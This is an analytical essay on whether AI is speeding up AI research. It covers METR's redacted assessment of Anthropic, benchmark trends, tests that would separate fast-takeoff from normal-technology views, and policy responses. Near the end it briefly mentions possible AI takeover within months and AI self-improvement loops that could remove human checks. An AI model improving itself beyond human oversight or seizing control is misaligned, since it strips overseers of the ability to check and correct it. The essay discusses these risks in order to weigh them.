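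The calculation assumes, less plausibly, that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. They may code with AI more than is useful, because it is fun and people misjudge how much it helps. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Anthropic's October filing gives more reason to doubt this assumption. It reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Under Kwa's formula, that would be a productivity gain of about 6.7 times. The two counts may not be comparable, since one is per engineer and the other per contributor. But if they are, either Anthropic's researchers more than doubled their productivity in about three months, or much of the new code adds little to research.

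Surveying researchers doesn't settle how much AI speeds up their work, because people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately, as METR (2026) admits of its own survey of technical workers. After Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the survey question and say how long people had spent answering it. Controlled trials, by contrast, can understate the speedup. METR (2026) found that its more recent trial was systematically missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so its estimate is probably too low.

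### Running the project

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which the writer Benjamin Todd extended this trend. He projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

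That is a large conclusion to draw from six months of data. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26 percent, so the figure depends on an AI's judgement of how much an AI contributed. The work Claude took over first was also presumably the easiest to hand over.

Some research processes are already close to automatic. The benchmark CORE-Bench gives an AI the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But CORE-Bench doesn't test whether AI can choose a question or design an experiment, because both are already done in a published paper. OpenAI said in September that people still set its priorities and judged which results to pursue. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet, without human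 involvement, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers there described "signs of life".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether the companies' models are improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try those models themselves. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its AI for the work.

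Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team also said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. The benchmark evidence alone gives these estimates:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
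| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A speedup of 1.9 would mean that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

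METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, so almost any later pace would look fast by comparison.

Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Adding recent unreleased models makes that harder to believe, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in the first Mythos model to human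 research. If so, part of the rise since October 2025 did not come from AI's help.

### Compute, hiring or AI?

A company can improve its models faster by buying chips faster, and METR checked for this. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company's score rises by 15 points a year, half from more training compute and half from better algorithms, and that its pace then rises to 29 points a year. If compute is still growing at the same rate, it still adds 7.5 points a year, so the other 21.5 must come from algorithms improving almost three times as fast as they were. METR had the real records of how much compute Anthropic used in each kind of training, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

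Hiring more people or finding a better training method could also explain the speedup. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

METR judged that other factors probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR arrived at the 80 percent figure by judgement after seeing the evidence, and calls it substantially uncertain.

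Outsiders can redraw the graph of scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the recent rise. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR lists what it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Calculating loop strength also requires the missing estimates of algorithmic progress.

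Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists further reasons for caution, all disclosed by METR. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR could also lose access to companies in future if it criticises their redactions, though it criticised Anthropic's anyway.

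METR's access revealed a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a large speedup from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of research. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said a factor above two was plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

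Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

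### Is Anthropic catching up?

The most interesting alternative explanation comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, that reasoning models caused the acceleration. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when companies introduced these models. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Nearly all of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast.

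Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were too weak to help much in 2024. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, since Anthropic may have made the same improvement in training a year later. If agents had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the best scores should be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two.

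This explanation fits METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025, and it might partly explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement about October 2026, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that judgement. For now, a reader who gives the public data more weight than METR's opinion could reasonably credit AI with much less than 80 percent.

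Growth in several companies' combined figures can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

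Recent progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index looks fast. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. Anthropic's acceleration, whatever its cause, has therefore not yet given it a lasting lead over its rivals.

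### When the tests run out

METR's time horizons also show an acceleration, but an earlier one. Understanding AI gives these figures for leading models on programming tasks:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons* gives the same three-and-a-half-month rate for recent models. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

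Epoch AI tests for acceleration using the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and doesn't count as acceleration. On that scale, the trend bent upward around 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. Most of the speedup therefore came before AI agents could do much research, so it can't be strong evidence that they caused it.

The time horizon would be a good place to look for a second bend in 2026, but METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its tests could measure. If a model solves nearly every task in a collection, the collection can't show whether its real horizon is 20 hours or 200. METR's November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that capabilities relevant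 to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. AECI has the same problem, because Anthropic's models get nearly perfect scores on more and more of the benchmarks it uses.

METR could write longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes. AI companies also concentrate their efforts on programming, so a long time horizon there may not carry over to other kinds of work.

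### Google DeepMind's steady line

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and investment in the organisation.

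Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He may have been describing a change since October. Or the two statements could both be true of the same period, if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI's help has kept the company's progress steady. The October report is stronger evidence because it uses an index and a count of code changes, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number. Either way, a company can have AI do most of its coding without its models visibly improving faster.

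### From a doubled pace to an explosion

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argues that a doubled pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers have sped up, their speedup must be the square of the speedup in algorithms. Allowing for some doubt about how much of the gain is due to AI, Cotra estimates that AI has made researchers 4 to 9 times as fast.

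Cotra then raises this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to speed researchers up by more and more to hold the new pace. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which she thinks fits surprisingly well.

Squaring makes the result very sensitive to the starting figure. If Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.4 times its earlier rate instead of doubling, and half of its earlier progress came from algorithms, then algorithms are improving 1.8 times as fast and researchers need to be sped up only about 3.2 times. That is close to what Kwa estimated from the company's code. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't show that AI did. The Slack polls add little, since staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

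Cotra says that if AI's help keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. This conclusion also depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

The public data don't show compounding yet. As far as nostalgebraist can tell from sparse and noisy scores, Anthropic's progress since late 2025 has been roughly linear, faster than before but not accelerating. An intelligence explosion would require progress to keep accelerating. But if Cotra is right that ideas are getting harder to find, AI's contribution must keep growing just to sustain the faster pace. A year of scores is too little to show whether it will grow fast enough to push loop strength above 1.

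## Which observations would tell the two views apart?

An observation helps decide between the two views only if it is much more probable under one than under the other. Most AI news fits both. Believers in fast takeoff expect record benchmark scores, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that a high score shows an AI can do a job. Both views also allow for AI writing most of the code at the leading companies, and for national output hardly changing in the early years.

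### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and with Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

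The statement depends on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. Until such AI exists, all six authors broadly expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When AI takes over one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up but "not dramatically so". They thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI might beat human experts on every benchmark that the leading developers were then reporting. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Neither result would therefore be much evidence for either side.

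Both sides predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and this already looks wrong. According to a passage by Patel that Smith quotes, in autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Because both sides made the prediction, its failure would be only weak evidence for one view over the other. It would count slightly more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because the *AI 2027* forecasters had agreed to this picture of 2029 "only barely". Those forecasters' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

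Narayanan and Kapoor say the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The first condition is clear, but it would be met very late, because on the fast-takeoff view, takeoff would be mostly over by the time strong AGI was in wide use.

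The statement gives no matching condition for *AI 2027*. Its team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, so its absence in 2035 would count against them. But that would be evidence about when takeoff starts, not how fast it goes. One reader asked what the authors would conclude if AI did 60 to 70 percent of AI research tasks by 2027 while people still supplied the original ideas. The statement doesn't answer that, though the authors wrote they were working on measurements to distinguish the two futures.

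### Seven observations

Neither side has endorsed a list of tests. The predictions in this table are inferences from what each side has written, and the dates are rough.

| Observation | Fast-takeoff view | Normal-technology view | When we could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth with compute held steady | Keeps speeding up | Stays steady or slows | 1–2 years, if companies publish their compute |
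| Acceleration across all developers | Each speeds up as AI takes over its research, and keeps speeding up | New methods give each a boost, which then levels off | 1–2 years |
| Research effort gained per point of capability | Rises past 15 percent | Stays below that, or falls back as new bottlenecks appear | Within a year, if companies measure it |
| Progress on hard-to-check tasks | Catches up soon after AI can do AI research | Remains slow, because AI needs real-world experience | 2–4 years |
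| Research without human steering | Progress jumps when people step back | People remain essential, or progress hardly changes | 1–3 years |
| Delay from new capability to productive use | Shrinks to months once AI can do whole jobs | Remains years or decades | 3–5 years |
| Output growth outside AI investment | Eventually far above modern rates | Rises by a percentage point or so | 5 years or more |

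The first observation is the most direct test of self-sustaining acceleration, but no company will stop buying chips to run it. Researchers can instead subtract the effect of extra compute, as METR did with Anthropic's private records. A long chip shortage would also provide a test. If AI progress kept speeding up for a year or two after the supply of chips stopped growing, that would seriously weaken the sceptics' argument about compute.

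Acceleration at several companies is easier to see but harder to interpret, because a new training method can spread from one company to the next. If AI is speeding up its own development, the companies that hand over the most research to AI should speed up the most, and should do so after handing it over. If all the companies speed up equally, regardless of how much of their research AI does, a shared method is the better explanation.

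For research effort, the trend matters more than the current level. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently added about 9 percent to research effort, while the loop needs roughly 15 percent. Both 9 percent in 2026 and some increase as AI becomes more useful are consistent with either view. But a sceptic would find it hard to explain a rise to 12 percent and then 16 if research kept yielding as much as before.

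Hard-to-check tasks separate Williams's first claim, about self-improvement, from his second, about superintelligence. Patel accepts that today's AI is uneven, and says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor. He expects narrow progress to become broad because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for images and much else. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models also proved useful elsewhere. So he expects AI researchers to produce as much general improvement in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

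Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions whether automated AI research would lead to general superintelligence, and notes that the industry has shifted from pursuing general intelligence to pursuing coding and AI research. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, makes the related objection that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

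Those would be better tests than another programming benchmark, because they measure how well an AI learns something new. But a company that trained its AI on thousands of unfamiliar video games might improve the first measure without producing a better video editor. It would be more convincing if AI soon became reliable at many messy jobs that nobody had specifically trained it for.

### The day people step back

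Research without human steering is probably the best of the seven tests, because both sides have predicted what would follow from nearly the same event. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects the resulting burst of progress to produce AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Narayanan predicts that even automating 100 percent of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no discontinuity. He argues that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people will do the work in between, which is hard to describe but still essential.

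Narayanan's precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected output to increase dramatically once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and he says they deliver software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for its users. He calls a similar result the default expectation for AI research, though not a guarantee.

The highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was still at zero when he wrote. If it reaches 80 percent in 2028 and the company's models then improve no faster than before, Patel will have been wrong about the main step in his argument. If they instead improve several times as fast, Narayanan will have been wrong about the main step in his. The result would be less clear if people kept doing the work between tasks and progress sped up anyway, because Narayanan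 would be right that people were still needed but wrong that they held the pace down.

The last two tests concern Williams's third claim, about the transformation of society. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* lists signs of rapid adoption, including a survey in which 62 percent of programmers already used AI to help them code. But the test has to measure the time between when an AI can first do a job and when firms get more done because of it. Even *AI 2027* forecasts gradual adoption before strong AGI, so a long delay in 2026 isn't evidence against it.

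Output growth is the slowest test, and it can't test versions of fast takeoff, like Yudkowsky's, in which growth stays ordinary until the end. Economists also have to exclude spending on data centres from the figures, which miss some real benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots. The answers implied that users' benefit was substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

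### One observation, then a second

Suppose a reader gives fast takeoff a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that some observation, such as acceleration at several developers, has a 50 percent chance of appearing in the next two years if takeoff will be fast and a 10 percent chance if it won't. These numbers are illustrative. Out of 100 cases, 20 would be fast takeoffs, and the observation would appear in 10 of them. It would also appear in 8 of the other 80. So if it appears, the chance of a fast takeoff rises to 10 in 18, or about 56 percent. If two years go by without it, the chance falls to 10 in 82, or about 12 percent.

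The starting probability still matters. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8 percent. Such a tripling isn't the same as a fast takeoff, but a reader who started at 8 percent would reach only about 30 percent after the same observation.

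A second observation often adds much less than the first because the two can share a cause. Suppose AI time horizons also start growing faster. One new training method could improve both sets of scores, so the two observations aren't independent. If they were, and the second had the same 50 and 10 percent chances as the first, it would raise the probability of fast takeoff from 56 to 86 percent. Suppose instead that, given the first observation, the second has an 80 percent chance if takeoff will be fast and a 60 percent chance if it won't. The probability then rises only to about 63 percent.

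People who follow AI closely can easily mistake ten graphs of benchmark scores for ten pieces of evidence, when they are closer to two. A benchmark result together with an unexpectedly short delay in some industry would be stronger evidence, since a better training method alone is less likely to produce both.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled justifies a smaller update than the one in the example. The joint statement already allowed for some acceleration before strong AGI, and hiring or new methods may explain part of the doubling. If a doubling had an 80 percent chance on the fast-takeoff view and a 40 percent chance otherwise, a reader who gave fast takeoff a 20 percent probability would raise it to 33 percent.

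### What companies could publish

Several of the tests depend on figures that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues drew up a list of data that they think companies could feasibly make public. These are the main items:

| Data | What outsiders have now | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train each model since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | Whether models improve because of better algorithms or larger training runs |
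| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Almost nothing on running AI | How much extra AI work adds to research |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Total headcount | How much of a speedup comes from hiring |
| Research gained from a slightly better model | Surveys of AI's overall effect | Whether one point of capability adds 15 percent |
| Results of AI working alone on real training problems | Benchmarks that are hard to compare | Whether the loop could run without people |
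| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Signs that large models gain more | Whether progress would continue if compute stopped growing |

People confuse the fourth item more often than the others, usually with the total benefit of using AI. Most productivity studies measure that benefit by comparing people who use AI with people who don't, but the loop depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds. Even if AI made researchers four times as productive, the next model could still add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want a randomised trial of extra capability. For example, a company could give a new model to half of its research teams a month before the others and compare their progress.

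Another question is whether good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The best experiment would randomly vary how much staff and compute teams get, but that is expensive. Companies could more cheaply ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Suppose doubling both would double progress. If staff and compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, doubling either one alone might increase progress by about 40 percent. If research needs them in fixed proportions, doubling only one would add nothing, and a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Managers could be wrong, but they have a better view of the bottleneck than outsiders do.

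Total research spending would also be useful, but only with a price index. If a company spends three times as much while the prices it pays fall by 20 percent, its research effort has grown 3.75-fold. No existing index fits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly while wages don't.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep much of this secret, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report showed. But publishing some items would reveal very little. For instance, a rival couldn't learn how to train a better model from the share of spending that goes to running AI.

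### Evidence that arrives late

Even good data may not settle the question in time. Suppose one company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a steady 28 points a year. Another company's score starts rising at the same pace, but the pace doubles every year. After six months, the first company's score has risen by 14 points and the second's by 17. Choosing different benchmarks could easily produce a gap that small. After a year the gains are 28 and 40 points, and after two years they are 56 and 121. By the time the difference is obvious, the second company is already improving at twice its original pace or more.

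Some measurements also become less reliable during an acceleration, which is when people need them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. If research effort suddenly starts growing twice as fast, efficiency growth takes time to catch up, so the estimated return halves at first even though research hasn't become harder. An observer could therefore report rapidly diminishing returns at the start of a real acceleration.

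This makes one sceptical finding harder to interpret. Smith reports that Garicano and Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more in research spending than the last, even though progress has accelerated. They conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. That may be right, but a lag between spending and results would also raise the cost for a while.

Early evidence can also make progress look greater than it is. Narayanan points out that an increase in researchers' output is easy to see, but whether science has advanced becomes clear only in retrospect. A company might celebrate thousands of successful AI experiments and learn a year later that few of them mattered. So early evidence can mislead both sides, and people have to decide what to do before anyone can be sure.

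### Acting before the answer

Many people who expect a fast takeoff think it would be reckless to wait for proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until they are much better at aligning AI and keeping it secure. Others want preparation rather than a pause. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives called on governments to prepare at once for a change that could be bigger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution (CMS, *‘We Must Act Now’*, 2026).

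Narayanan and Kapoor would rather focus on how people deploy AI than on how fast its capabilities improve. They favour resilience, which means preparing institutions to respond to harms that nobody can predict. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), Narayanan says his framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it. He also warns that people who rush to make money before AI replaces them may waste the best time in history to build skills that complement it.

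The two sides agree on more policies than this suggests. Their six-author statement in Asterisk calls for stronger whistleblower protection, independent audits, and governments that understand the technology and watch for a secret intelligence explosion. It also recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and not letting current AI control critical systems. Transparency rules would also produce some of the missing evidence, so they are worth having on either view.

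Narayanan goes further and argues that governments should consider regulating research in which AI improves itself with no human involvement. He doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, but he thinks people need regular chances to check what AI is doing, and a closed loop could remove them. He welcomes OpenAI's statement that companies shouldn't pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely. This agreement matters because a rule against closed loops would restrict the process that believers in fast takeoff fear most.

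The disagreement is mainly about measures that would do substantial harm themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff would do 50 units of harm, which either reporting rules or a pause could prevent. If the rules would do 1 unit of harm, they are worth adopting at any probability of fast takeoff above 2 percent. If the pause would do 20, it is worth adopting only above 40 percent. The reader who started at 20 percent should support the rules immediately, but the pause only after an observation as strong as the one that raised the figure to 56 percent. But a pause that comes too late prevents less harm, so if the evidence will arrive late, that is a reason to act at a lower probability.

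The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote on 20 November 2026 that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He has become increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have.

There is good reason to agree with him about some risks. In the example of the two companies, the one with steady progress takes a little over four years to gain the 121 points that the other gains in two. If an AI at that level could help someone build a biological weapon, people would need protection from it in either case, and the explosion would only mean they needed it sooner.

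Other risks depend on the speed itself. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if capabilities accelerated, a company or country with a small technical lead could gain vastly more power than its rivals, and engineers would have less time to put safeguards in place. Workers might also find it harder to adjust to the same change if it came faster. For these risks, the difference between two years and four could matter a great deal.
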